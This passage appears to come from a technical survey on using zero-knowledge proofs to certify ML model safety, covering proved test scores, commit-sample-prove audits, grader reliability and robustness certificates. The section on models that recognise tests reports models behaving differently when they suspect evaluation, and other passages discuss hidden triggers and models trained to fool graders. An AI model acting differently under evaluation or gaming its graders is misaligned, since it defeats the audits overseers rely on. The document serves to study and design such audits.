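The provider can then prove in zero knowledge that it holds a valid mathematical certificate. The ZKUNSAT protocol lets a prover convince a verifier that a logical formula has no solution without revealing the derivation. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2026) reduces the prover's memory use, which had made the protocol hard to apply to large real-world formulas.

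The verifier also relies on the theorem that connects the check to the guarantee. In the toy case, this is the short argument about the two terms. The theorem contains no secrets, so the verifier can work through it without the provider's help.

### The argument from a proof to safety

A regulator who wants to conclude from a valid proof that a service is safe needs five premises:

1. The proof system is sound, and its developers built it correctly.
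2. The encoded check is the stated test, and it applies to the committed model.
3. Passing the test implies that the model has the property over the inputs that matter.
4. The property is what safety requires.
5. The certified model is the one in use.

If all five are true, the model in use is safe in the intended sense. If any is false, the model may still be safe, but the proof doesn't show it.

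Cryptography is well suited to Premise 1. Security proofs derive soundness from assumptions that cryptographers have long studied. But these proofs apply to a protocol on paper, while the verifier runs a program. FlashProve exists as a paper, a protocol written in the proof assistant Lean, and running code, and Help Net Security reports that the team does not promise that all three agree.

Cryptography establishes only part of premise 2. The commitment's binding property and knowledge soundness ensure that the committed weights satisfy the encoded equations. Someone still has to read the equations and confirm that they express the stated test. Without the range check on the toy weights, for example, the equations would express only a claim about remainders. An outsider can check the equations if the provider publishes the encoding, so verifiers don't have to take the provider's word for premise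 2.

Premise 3 depends on statistics, a theorem or evidence about training, depending on the form of the claim. Cryptography contributes very little to it. Luck and colleagues point out that soundness applies to a fixed statement, which names one particular audit set. In their experiments, a model was over 99% accurate on the audit set but less than 30% accurate on new cases from the same distribution, without violating the soundness of any proof.

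The same failure occurs without machine learning. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) proposes zero-knowledge audits as a response to deception like the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which the company's diesel engines detected a laboratory test and changed their behaviour for its duration. But Volkswagen could have supplied a valid zero-knowledge proof of the laboratory results, because the cars did pass in the laboratory and the deception lay in how they behaved on the road.

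A theorem can give premise 3 much firmer support, but only inside the region it covers. The toy model's limit of 12 units applies up to weight class 4. A patient in class 5 without kidney damage gets 15 units. If the hospital treats such patients, the theorem does not cover all the inputs that matter.

Premise 4 requires a judgement about medicine, law or ethics. The weights (0, 0) pass both range checks, so a model that recommends no drug for anyone could get a certificate for the dose limit. The certificate would be correct, but patients who need the drug would go untreated. A better specification would add a minimum dose, but no proof system can detect that this requirement is missing.

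Premise 5 also rests partly on cryptography, because proofs of inference support it only for the answers that someone checks.

Cryptography therefore supports premises 1 and 2 and part of premise 5. To see roughly how much this limits the whole argument, suppose a verifier gives a 95% chance to each of premises 1, 2 and 5, and 60% to each of premises 3 and 4, with each estimate conditional on the premises before it. With these invented numbers, the chance that all five hold is about 31%. Making premises 1, 2 and 5 certain would raise it only to 36%, while raising premises 3 and 4 to 80% each instead would bring it to 55%. For a small model with a clear specification, the cryptography could easily be the weaker part. For a general-purpose language model, premises 3 and 4 are probably much less likely to hold than the others.

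### A dangerous model with valid proofs

Suppose a provider commits to a language model that gives working instructions for a chemical weapon to anyone who asks. The provider attaches a valid proof of inference to every answer, and its customers check every proof. Premise 1 is true, and so is premise 2 if the stated test is only that the committed model produced the answer. Checking every proof also gives premise 5 more support than it would have in any real service. The model is still dangerous, even though the proofs worked correctly.

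A million proofs of inference establish a million claims of the form f(W, x) = y, none of which includes a condition on what y may contain. Even if all million answers were harmless, the proofs would establish only that the model behaved well on those inputs. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) accordingly classes proofs of inference among approaches that prove something other than correctness.

In this case, the proofs can show that the model is unsafe. Isac and colleagues' point about counterexamples applies to a secret model too, because a proof of inference lets a verifier confirm a violation without having the weights. If a provider claims that its dosing model never exceeds 12 units in the region, a proof that the model gives the patient (4, 0) 16 units refutes the claim. In the same way, one proved reply with weapon instructions refutes a claim that the committed model never gives them.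 As with random audits, a refusal to produce the proof has to count as a failure.

Another approach is to prove that each answer is correct. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) note that developers usually measure accuracy as an average over many inputs, which doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is correct. They propose training models to prove to a verifier that their individual answers are correct. Slides from an MIT course on this work write the claim as f(x) = f*(x), where f is the model and f* gives the correct answer to every question. The verifier must have at most a small chance δ of accepting an incorrect answer, even from a dishonest prover.

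A proof could show that an answer is correct instead of showing that a particular model produced it. A customer with such a proof might not care which model was used. But this approach needs a precise definition of a correct answer and a procedure for checking it. If the question asks for the factors of a large number, the customer can check the answer by multiplying them. Nobody has a comparable procedure for checking whether a reply about chemistry would help someone build a weapon.

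### Valid proofs and the size of a model

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026), which Song cites on oversized models, shows that a valid proof of inference doesn't establish that the committed weights do any substantial computation. Gong, Liu and Li emphasise that this is not a soundness flaw, because the proved equations don't require any minimum amount of work.

The mistake is to assume that premise 2 refers to a stronger test than the one the provider proved. Gong and colleagues found this misreading in public explanations of the technology. The glossary published by Ledger, which makes cryptocurrency hardware wallets, describes such a certificate as containing the model's size and confirming "that a certain computation has been done".

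The finding has fairly limited consequences for safety certificates, since a proved test score or dose limit remains correct. It also concerns providers that overstate a model's size. A provider couldn't use the same gap to pass off a large model as a small one and escape a rule that applies only above a certain size, because the declared architecture still has to produce the answer.

The proof gives a verifier no grounds for treating a model's declared size as evidence of its quality. A hospital might assume that a model with 400 billion weights has better medical knowledge than one with 4 billion, but it would have to test the model's medical knowledge directly.

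### Is the difference only one of degree?

One might object that the distinction between models and computations is artificial, because any test is itself a computation, so a provider can prove that its model passes any test a regulator can write down. Scaramuzza and colleagues come close to this view when they suggest that zero-knowledge audits can verify the use of an approved model, a fair dataset "or any other arbitrary requirement".

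The objection is largely right for guarantees over a region. If the toy model accepts only whole numbers, the region contains 12 patients. The provider can prove the dose for each one, so the guarantee amounts to a perfect score on a fixed dataset. A language model with a maximum input length also has a finite number of possible inputs, so a finite computation could in principle check a claim about all of them.

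A theorem also supports the objection. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, covers Shamir's 1992 result that every problem in the class PSPACE has an interactive proof. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Trying every prompt in turn needs little memory, since the computer can erase each prompt before it starts the next. So a claim such as "no prompt of up to 1,024 tokens produces this forbidden string" has an interactive proof that a fast verifier could check.

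The definition gives the prover unlimited computing power, which real providers don't have. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵¹²⁰ prompts of exactly 1,024 tokens, too many for a provider to search one by one. Isac and colleagues note that verifying neural networks is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on every network. Some models will have short mathematical certificates that avoid the search. For the rest, the obstacle is the amount of computation, which is an enormous difference but still one of degree.

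The objection does not hold for failure rates. The provider cannot compute today what share of next year's patients will get a wrong dose, even with unlimited computing power, because that share depends on who comes to the hospital. The objector could replace next year's patients with a public list of a million past patients. The provider could then prove the exact error rate on that list, since calculating it is a finite computation. But whether future patients will resemble those on the list depends on the hospital, and would change if it opened a children's ward.

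A regulator can likewise define "safe" as passing a certain set of tests. Every safety claim then becomes provable, but the definition may be a bad one. Scaramuzza and colleagues note that an audit requires a predefined baseline, which may be technical specifications, legal requirements or voluntary ethical principles. "Any other arbitrary requirement" can therefore only mean one that someone has already turned into an exact check. If the check leaves out a danger, a model with that danger can pass, and the proof that it passed will be valid.

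## Proving a score on test inputs

Researchers first proved accuracy scores for particular types of model, such as decision trees and image classifiers. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) introduced a general procedure, called verifiable evaluation, for proving a model's score on a fixed dataset. The procedure accepts models in ONNX, a standard file format that covers most neural networks.

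It has four steps:

1. The provider translates the model into equations and publishes a hash of the weights, along with a small key for checking proofs.
2. It runs the model on a test dataset in the ordinary way and records each input and output.
3. For each recorded pair, it proves that weights with the published hash give this output on this input.
4. It combines the proofs into a certificate for the total score.

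A later proof of inference against the same hash links an answer to that score.

In the simplest version of step 4, the provider publishes all the individual proofs and outputs, and anyone can count the errors. Outsiders can also look for problems that the provider didn't report. South and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system whose overall accuracy hides much better results for white and male faces. But competitors could use the published outputs to train a copy of the model.

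Alternatively, the provider can add a further proof that the individual proofs are valid and that, say, 95% of the outputs are correct, without revealing the outputs. This protects the model better but can hide uneven performance. If 1,000 of 10,000 test faces belong to a minority group, a system with 60% accuracy for that group and 98.9% for everyone else scores 95% overall. A verifier who cares about the group has to ask for a separate score. Some newer proof systems are well suited to combining proofs this way. Wang designed the proofs for ZK-DeepSeek, a provable version of the language model DeepSeek-V3, so that a provider can combine many of them into one proof of constant size.

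### Costs in 2024 and since

South and colleagues measured the time needed to prove a single inference. The last column below is that time multiplied by 10,000, the number of test images in MNIST. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits that they used for their smaller networks.

| Model | Weights | One proof | 10,000 proofs in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 30 | 0.1 s | 17 minutes |
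| Small fully connected network | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 50 minutes |
| Small image network | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 9 hours |
| LSTM (an older type of sequence model) | 29,000 | 35 s | 4 days |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 16 days |
| nanoGPT (a very small language model) | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 322 days |

For nanoGPT, each inference produces one token, and the proving key alone was 219 GB. The provider can generate the whole reply first and then prove its tokens in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work. Verifying each proof took under three seconds in every case. Some benchmarks, such as programming tests, are harder to prove results on because a proof that hides the code the model wrote would also have to show that the code runs correctly.

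Proving a test score has since become a standard category in the field. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a scheme in which the weights are secret, while the dataset, the commitment and the pass mark are public. Proving has also become much faster. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) estimate that it takes 131 seconds to prove one pass over 512 tokens for a model with 13 billion weights, about 50,000 times as many as nanoGPT. The estimate adds up separate measurements of the main operations on synthetic numbers, so a complete run could take longer.

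At FlashProve's measured speed of 110 tokens per second for a model with 400 billion weights, one GPU would take about 26 hours to prove a test of 10,000 requests with 1,024 tokens each. Computing power is therefore no longer the main obstacle to a proved test of this size. South and colleagues had already warned that such a certificate "is only as useful as the evaluation itself".

### Test sets that the provider has already seen

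A provider that knows the audit set before it commits to its weights can prepare a model that does well on those cases and badly on others. This can produce the gap that Luck and colleagues found between accuracy on the audit set (over 99%) and on fresh cases (under 30%). In another of their experiments, the difference between a model's rates of favourable decisions for men and women was close to 0 on the audit set and close to 1, the largest possible value, on other cases.

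Some natural safeguards don't help. A proof of training would show only that the provider followed the declared procedure on training data it chose. Luck and colleagues compared the training data with the audit set using two standard statistical tests and found nothing suspicious. In some experiments, knowing only a small part of the audit set was enough to game the audit.

The effect seems weaker for neural networks, but the evidence is thin because most of the experiments used decision trees, which can fit a list of known cases exactly. A neural network trained on employment data from the US census reached 88.8% on the audit set and 69.8% on held-out cases. Luck and colleagues did not test language models, but these can have the same problem even when the provider is honest, because a public benchmark can end up in the training data by accident.

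Luck and colleagues also examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six are vulnerable as designed. The other three don't specify when the provider sees the test cases, but their designers suggest using public datasets, which would make these schemes vulnerable too. One of the six, P2NIA, has a more basic weakness because it includes no cryptographic proof that the reported outputs came from the model. Luck and colleagues don't claim the proofs in the other five are technically incorrect.

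Three schemes avoid the problem. FairProof issues a fairness certificate for each customer's case and needs no audit set. OATH has customers take part in the audit so that the auditor can check the model on real queries after deployment. In a 2022 protocol by Kang and colleagues, the provider commits to its model and the client commits to its test set before either reveals anything. Both also put down a deposit, and the provider loses its deposit if it can't prove the promised accuracy.

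### Commit, sample, prove

Luck and colleagues generalise the idea of committing first into a protocol that they call commit-sample-prove:

1. The provider commits to its weights and sends the commitment to the auditor.
2. The auditor draws n test cases independently at random from a distribution D and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed model passes a test predicate on those cases.
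4. The auditor accepts if the proof is valid.

The order makes the auditor's test set independent of the model, which the proof alone can't do, so ordinary statistics apply.

A sample rarely has exactly the same error rate as the distribution it comes from, so the protocol needs three conditions, separated by a margin δ:

- The requirement is that the model's true error rate over D is at most t.
- The test predicate is that its observed error rate on the sample is at most t + δ.
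- The guarantee after a pass is that its true error rate is at most t + 2δ.

Suppose t is 5% and δ is 2 percentage points. An honest provider aims for a true error rate of 5% or less, the auditor accepts an observed rate of up to 7%, and a certificate guarantees a true rate of at most 9%, except with a small probability.

Hoeffding's inequality limits that chance. For any model fixed before the sampling, the observed and true error rates differ by δ or more with probability at most 2exp(−2nδ²). If models pass with an observed rate of 7% or less, that rate must be off by at least 2 points to fail a model with a true rate of 5% or pass one with a true rate above 9%, so the bound with δ = 0.02 covers both mistakes.

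With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.02, the exponent is 2 × 10,000 × 0.0004 = 8, and 2exp(−8) is about 0.0007. So the auditor rejects a good model or accepts a bad one at most about once in 1,500 audits. The protocol does not guarantee the outcome for models with a true rate between 5% and 9%, and a model at 7% passes about half the time.

Narrowing this range takes many more test cases because the formula squares the margin. Halving δ to 0.01 takes 40,000 cases for the same bound, and reducing it to 0.001 takes four million. But Hoeffding's inequality gives a very loose bound when errors are rare. A calculation specific to a true error rate of 9% puts the chance of passing below one in 100 billion, so an auditor with a tighter bound could use a smaller sample or a stricter threshold.

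Nearly all the remaining risk in a certificate comes from the sampling, because the proof system's own chance of error is tiny. Liang and colleagues calculate about 127 bits of security for their system, or an error chance of roughly 2⁻¹²⁷.

A provider can exploit that risk by trying repeatedly. If it submits 1,000 bad models, each tested on a fresh sample of 10,000 cases, the bound on the probability that at least one passes rises to 0.67, which offers no protection. To keep the total risk at 0.0007, the auditor needs about 18,600 cases per attempt. Samples of that size are feasible, but the auditor has to know how many attempts the provider has made, including those with other auditors.

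Certificates of fairness need more data. For the difference in favourable decisions between two groups, Luck and colleagues set the pass mark at t + 2δ and the guarantee at t + 4δ. The bound is 4exp(−2mδ²), where m is the number of cases from the smaller group. If that group makes up 5% of the population, a random sample of 10,000 contains about 500 of its members. With δ = 0.02, the bound is then above 1, so it guarantees nothing. An auditor would need about 200,000 random cases, or a separate sample from each group, to lower the bound to 0.0013.

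Liang and colleagues use the same order of steps for language models, but their theorem covers only the score on the sequences that the auditor picked. Extending it to a distribution would take some care, because Hoeffding's inequality needs scores within a fixed range. Their default score is the model's loss, which measures how little probability the model gives to the actual next token and can be arbitrarily large on a single token. For safety, they propose measuring the loss on examples of refusals. A low loss would show that the model gives these refusals a high probability, which is weaker evidence than the replies it writes itself. They caution against treating a certificate as a broader guarantee of safety.

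Third parties who rely on the certificate also have to trust the auditor. A customer can check the proof but can't tell from it whether the auditor drew the cases at random, or whether the auditor showed them to the provider in advance. The provider could publish its commitment in a dated public record, and the auditor could commit to a large pool of cases and let a public source of random numbers select the sample. The customer would then have to trust only that the pool was suitable and that the auditor had kept it secret.

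### Rare failures

Many safety requirements concern failures that should almost never happen. Suppose the committed model answers 10,000 random requests without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is at most about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model receiving a million requests a day would fail about 300 times a day.

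The auditor would need three million tests without a failure to bring the limit down to one failure a day. At FlashProve's speed, the proofs for full-length requests would take one GPU about 323 days, or 100 GPUs a little over three days. Judging the replies would be harder, because at one minute per reply, human reviewers would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person.

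Testing only the dangerous types of request is far more efficient than sampling all traffic. Suppose one request in 10,000 asks for dangerous information, and the model can fail only on those. A random sample of 10,000 requests contains about one of them. If the auditor instead tests 10,000 dangerous requests and finds no failures, the model fails on at most 3 in 10,000 of them. Across all traffic, that is at most 3 failures per 100 million requests, or about one a month at a million requests a day. For this calculation, the auditor must know which requests are dangerous, how common they are and what real ones look like.

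### Where the test cases come from

The guarantee holds only for the distribution the auditor samples from, so it matters who chooses that distribution. The provider often has the best records of real use, but it has a reason to leave out difficult cases. A proof can show that a sample came from a committed pool of records but not that the pool is complete. In P2NIA, the provider generates the audit data itself, so it largely controls the result.

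Customers could supply the cases instead. In OATH, customers commit to their queries and the answers they received, and send these commitments to the auditor. Luck and colleagues note that OATH assumes providers and customers don't collude. A provider that broke this assumption could create fake customers who ask thousands of easy questions.

Digital signatures would make it harder to add invented cases to the test set. Luck and colleagues suggest that individuals could sign their own records in training data, and the same idea would work for test data. A hospital could sign each patient record, and the auditor would accept only signed records. But signatures only show who vouches for each record, and a set of authentic records can still be unrepresentative.

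The distribution can also change after the audit. Suppose a dosing model has a certificate for an error rate of at most 9%, and the hospital then opens a ward for a group of patients that the sample didn't include. If these patients make up 10% of all patients and the model gets all of them wrong, the overall error rate could reach 0.9 × 9% + 10% = 18.1%. The certificate remains valid for the old population. A regulator could give certificates an expiry date or require a new sample whenever the use of the model changes.

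Adversaries cause a more serious problem because they don't choose their requests at random. Suppose one request in a million makes a model reveal weapon instructions. A test of 10,000 random requests has about a 1% chance of including one of these. But an attacker who finds one can send it repeatedly, and the model will fail every time. A provider that has hidden a trigger in the model can do the same. A certificate for average behaviour gives no protection in either case.

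South and colleagues suggest that a verifiable evaluation could include red-teaming, in which testers search for inputs that cause failures, and the proof would cover the results of the search. Hoeffding's inequality would no longer apply, because the testers would choose later inputs in response to earlier answers. If a skilled team finds no failures, this may be better evidence of how the model would handle attackers than a random sample gives, but nobody can convert that evidence into an error probability without assumptions about how attackers work.

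### Reusing an audit set

A zero-knowledge proof hides the weights from the auditor, but the provider still sees the test cases because it has to run the model on them. After a failed audit, the provider could train on those cases and submit a new model. Luck and colleagues conclude that audits are unlikely to be secure if they use public test data, or if they reuse data after the provider has learned a substantial part of it.

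They describe three alternatives. The auditor can collect fresh data for every audit, which is a heavy burden if the provider often changes the model. At 10,000 labelled cases per audit, monthly updates would require 120,000 new cases a year. The auditor and provider can also use secure multiparty computation, cryptographic methods that let them run the test together while each keeps its own data secret. This would protect the test set so it could be reused, but would add to the overhead of the proofs. Or the auditor can test the model continuously on customers' queries, which gives no assurance before deployment.

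South and colleagues also consider private benchmarks. A provider could publish only the hash of a dataset and prove that each new model scores better on the dataset than the last. They acknowledge that such a score is uninformative without further facts about the dataset. The results of Luck and colleagues imply that even a full description wouldn't be enough, because the provider would have known the test cases before committing to each model.

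A regulator's private benchmark is more useful, but each audit uses up some of its cases because the provider sees them. With a pool of 100,000 cases, a regulator could run ten audits of 10,000 cases without repeating any. Providers would also have to keep their samples secret from each other, or the tenth could train on the cases the first nine had seen.

### Labels and graders

To calculate an error rate, the auditor needs the correct answer to each case. The recorded answers, called labels, contain mistakes, but the proof treats them as correct. If 3% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model has a measured error rate of 3%, and a model that copies the labellers' mistakes scores better. The test for equal rates of favourable decisions avoids this problem because it compares the model's decisions with each other, not with correct answers.

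Most questions about the safety of language models have no single correct answer, so someone has to judge each reply, and developers often use a second model to do it. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) shows how to prove that a score came from a committed reward model, which is a model trained to rate other models' replies. For reward models with 1 to 8 billion weights, a complete proof took 49.8 to 206.1 seconds. At that speed, proving the scores of 10,000 replies one after another would take about 6 to 24 days.

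An auditor that can read the replies doesn't need a proof of grading, because it can run its own grader. Such proofs are useful when the provider wants to keep the replies secret, or when the grader's owner won't reveal it.

Liao and colleagues don't claim to prove that the grader is well trained, unbiased or aligned. Mistakes by the grader carry over into the certificate. If a grader misses 20% of harmful replies and flags none of 10,000 replies, the upper limit on the true rate of harmful replies is almost 4 in 10,000, compared with 3 in 10,000 for a grader that misses none.

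This adjustment assumes that the grader misses harmful replies at a steady rate. A provider that knows the grader can train its model to write harmful replies that the grader accepts, and fresh prompts wouldn't expose this. The auditor should therefore keep the grader secret, like the test cases, until the provider has committed to its weights, or have people check a random selection of the grader's judgements.

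### Models that recognise a test

Commit-sample-prove prevents the provider from preparing for particular test cases, but the model might still notice that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 expressed awareness of being tested in roughly 9% of the transcripts from one alignment evaluation. Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats the rate of such remarks as a lower bound on how often models recognise tests.

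The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it seemed to suspect a test, and in 39% of the others. This is only a correlation, and in one episode the model wrote that it was probably in a simulated test, then carried out the hazardous instruction. Experiments that change this awareness directly have also produced conflicting results. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* cites one in which suppressing it made Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehave more often in some scenarios. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites another in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight models. According to *A Calibrated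 Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), at least one outside evaluator withheld its alignment assessment of a model because the model appeared to recognise the test.

In principle, random sampling solves this problem. The committed model is a fixed procedure, and its input is the only information it receives about whether it is being tested. If the auditor randomly samples complete inputs from real use, including system prompts and tool outputs, nothing in them distinguishes a test from an ordinary request. The model's failure rate on the sample is then an unbiased estimate of its failure rate in use, even if it would behave deceptively on recognizable tests.

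Real dangerous requests are rare, so auditors usually have to invent them. A model may recognise invented requests and behave better on them. If it does, finding no failures in 10,000 invented requests would put an upper bound on the failure rate only for requests that look like tests, and testing only dangerous requests, though efficient, would lose most of its value.

An auditor could instead sample requests that the service has already answered, ask for a proof of each answer and grade the answers. *NanoZK* lists such sampling among its intended uses. The requests came from ordinary use, so the model could not have recognised them as a test. However, the auditor would find any harm only after it had happened, and would have to see customers' private conversations. The sample would also contain few rare requests. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, the auditor would have to go through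 about 100 million past requests to find 10,000 dangerous ones.

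## Proving a guarantee for every input in a region

Random tests give little protection against an attacker who searches for rare failures. A guarantee for every input in a region also covers inputs that nobody has tried. The most studied guarantee of this kind is local robustness. A classifier f is locally robust at an input x₀, with radius ε, if

f(x) = f(x₀) for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε.

The distance ‖x − x₀‖ is often defined as the largest change in any single input number. For an image with brightness values from 0 to 1, robustness with ε = 0.01 means that altering any number of pixels by up to 0.01 each cannot change the classification.

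PANDA, which Zhong and colleagues built to prove such claims about secret models, accepts claims of the more general form C·f(x) ≤ u for every x in the region, where f(x) is the list of output scores and C and u are public numbers. For local robustness, the claim is that no other class scores higher than the class of x₀ anywhere in the region. The dose limit of 12 units from the earlier toy model also fits this form if the provider rescales the inputs so that the region has equal sides.

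### Bounding each layer

Take a network with an input x₁ between 0.9 and 1.1 and an input x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. It has two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and its output is h₁ − h₂ − 0.2. A verification program can bound the output one layer at a time:

1. x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and at most 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7, so x₂ − x₁ lies between −0.7 and −0.3.
2. After the ReLUs, h₁ lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and h₂ is 0.
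3. The output is at least 0.3 − 0 − 0.2 = 0.1 and at most 0.7 − 0 − 0.2 = 0.5.

The output is therefore positive for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region.

Intervals like these can be too wide because they are computed separately for h₁ and h₂, which depend on the same inputs. Suppose the output is h₁ + h₂ and the region is larger, so that d = x₁ − x₂ ranges from −0.3 to 0.5. The upper bounds are 0.5 for h₁ and 0.3 for h₂, so the bound on their sum is 0.8. But the two units are never positive at the same time, so the true maximum is 0.5. A claim that the output never exceeds 0.6 would be true, but the intervals couldn't prove it.

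CROWN, the algorithm inside PANDA, bounds each unit by straight lines instead of fixed numbers. Over this range, each ReLU stays on or below the line that joins its values at the two ends:

- h₁ ≤ 0.625d + 0.1875
- h₂ ≤ −0.375d + 0.1875
- h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.25d + 0.375

The last line is highest at d = 0.5, where it equals the true maximum of 0.5. In a deeper network, CROWN substitutes the lines for one layer into those for the next until it has bounded the output by a linear function of the inputs, whose extreme values are easy to calculate.

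CROWN's bounds can be loose too. Its lower line for each unit is either 0 or the unit's own input, and the usual rule picks d for h₁ and 0 for h₂. This gives h₁ + h₂ ≥ d ≥ −0.3, although the sum is never negative. CROWN therefore fails to prove that h₁ + h₂ + 0.1 is positive. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes, and with slope 0 for both units it proves the claim. Another option is to split the region into the cases d ≥ 0 and d < 0 and bound each separately. Tools that keep splitting can eventually settle any claim about a ReLU network in exact arithmetic, but the number of cases can grow exponentially. CROWN alone is incomplete, so its failure to prove a claim doesn't show that the claim is false.

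### Proving the run or checking the result

The provider could translate the whole verification program into equations and prove in zero knowledge that it ran correctly on the committed weights. This takes a lot of computation when the program searches for an answer, because the proof must also cover the failed attempts.

A zero-knowledge proof that a verification tool ran correctly could be valid even if a mistake in the tool made its claim about the model false. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight of the 13 competing tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such answer, while NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94.

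Alternatively, the provider can run any program in private and then prove that it holds a valid mathematical certificate. In the first toy case, the certificate is the list of intervals, and the proof shows that each interval follows from the weights and the intervals before it. This saves work only when checking a certificate is easier than finding it. For plain intervals, the two take about the same effort, but when finding the certificate requires a long search, checking it can take far less. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs from the tools as a longer-term goal for the competition, so providers can't yet expect every tool to supply a certificate.

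### PANDA

PANDA combines the two approaches. The proof repeats CROWN's matrix arithmetic but only checks the lines that CROWN chose. It works as follows:

1. The provider and the verifier agree on x₀, ε, the architecture and the claim.
2. The provider runs an integer version of CROWN outside the proof.
3. It commits to the weights and to every line and bound that CROWN produced.
4. It proves that the matrix arithmetic is correct, and that each line lies on the correct side of its activation function (the non-linear function that a unit applies, such as ReLU).
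5. It proves that the final bound satisfies the claim.

For ReLU, the bounding lines are simple to check. The upper line must match the function at both ends of the interval, and the lower line must pass through zero with slope 0 or 1.

Some networks use smooth S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid. For these, the proof must show that a line stays above the curve at every point in an interval, and checking a sample of points would miss the ones in between. Four comparisons are enough, because the distance between the line and the curve is smallest either at an end of the interval or where the two have the same slope, and an S-shaped curve has at most two points with a given slope.

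A point of equal slope can also lie outside the interval, where the comparison is irrelevant. If the provider disclosed this, it would reveal something about the interval, which depends on the secret weights. Zhong and colleagues avoid this by requiring (u − z)(line(z) − curve(z)) ≥ 0, where u is the right end of the interval and z is the right-hand point of equal slope. If z lies inside the interval, the first factor is positive, so the line must be on or above the curve at z. If z lies outside, the first factor is negative, so the line must be on or below the curve at z, as CROWN's lines always are in that case. The same inequality covers both cases, so the verifier doesn't learn which one applies.

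The largest networks tested have 2.9 million weights and classify handwritten digits from MNIST. All times below are for a single processor core.

| Network | Proving | Verification | Claims that CROWN could prove (of up to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 4 layers, ReLU | 226 s | 9.6 s | 100 |
| Digits, 4 layers, tanh (S-shaped) | 334 s | 14.3 s | 99 |
| Risk level of medical questions | 23 s | 0.8 s | 54 |
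| Robot detection from text | 20 s | 0.8 s | 3 |
| Safe actions for a lunar lander | 37 s | 1.5 s | 18 |

The last column shows that CROWN could prove only three claims in 100 tests of the robot-detection network. The other 97 may include both false claims and true ones that CROWN's bounds are too loose to prove, and PANDA can't tell which are which. A regulator that demanded PANDA certificates would probably reject some robust models.

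Zhong and colleagues note that PANDA reveals the model's architecture, although a provider could hide the exact dimensions by adding dummy layers. They tested code without zero knowledge and warn against using it to protect secret weights, but they expect the full version to be only a small constant factor slower. They also acknowledge that they haven't proved that PANDA's rounded checks imply robustness, even for the integer network.

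The last limit is that PANDA's rescaling step always rounds down, which is harmless for a lower bound but can make an upper bound too small. Suppose the claim is that some score never exceeds 0 and CROWN's upper bound is 0.04. With a scale factor of 10, this becomes 0.4 and rounds down to 0, so the check passes even though CROWN's bound doesn't support the claim. PANDA's scale factors are much larger, and its bounds mostly differed from CROWN's by a few per cent. Zhong and colleagues ran PANDA only on claims that CROWN had accepted, and PANDA accepted them all. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether PANDA ever accepts a claim that CROWN rejects, which is the dangerous kind of error. They point to a concurrent system, Azkaban, that keeps its bounds valid after rounding but has slower and larger proofs.

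The verifier also has to know x₀, which may be a patient's record. In *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, Song, Luan and colleagues (2026) instead have the data owner and the model owner run CROWN jointly, without revealing the data or the model to each other. This takes 0.1 to 200 seconds. Zhong and colleagues object that the protocol assumes the model owner follows the rules, and that outsiders can't check the result. It therefore doesn't protect against a dishonest model owner.

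### Fairness for one person

A certificate can also cover how a model treats a particular customer. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses local individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar apart from a sensitive feature, such as gender, get the same decision. For a customer x*, the certificate gives a radius ε. If the certificate is valid, anyone whose other features lie within distance ε of the customer's would get the same decision as the customer, whatever their gender.

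FairProof turns this into a robustness problem. It fixes the sensitive feature at each possible value in turn, measures how far the customer's other features are from the nearest point where the decision changes, and reports the smallest of these distances.

FairProof measures it using the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into flat-sided cells and is linear inside each one. A search starts in the customer's cell and crosses the nearest walls first, until it reaches a wall where the decision changes. In the first toy network, the sign of the output changes where x₁ − x₂ = 0.2. The centre of the region, (1, 0.5), is 0.3/√2, or about 0.21, from that line.

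The proof checks five facts about the search without repeating all of it: the first cell contains the customer, the distances are correct, each new cell borders the previous one, the provider took the walls in order of distance, and the decision changes at the last wall. The exact distance to a wall would take a lot of computation to prove, so FairProof uses the distance to the infinite plane containing the wall, which is never longer. The certificate may therefore understate a model's fairness.

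The reduction also requires that the customer get the same decision under every value of the sensitive feature. A model that accepts every man and rejects every woman never changes its decision within either group, so both distances would be unlimited. The main steps that Yadav and colleagues list don't include checking that the decisions match, so a customer should also ask for a proof of the decision under each value.

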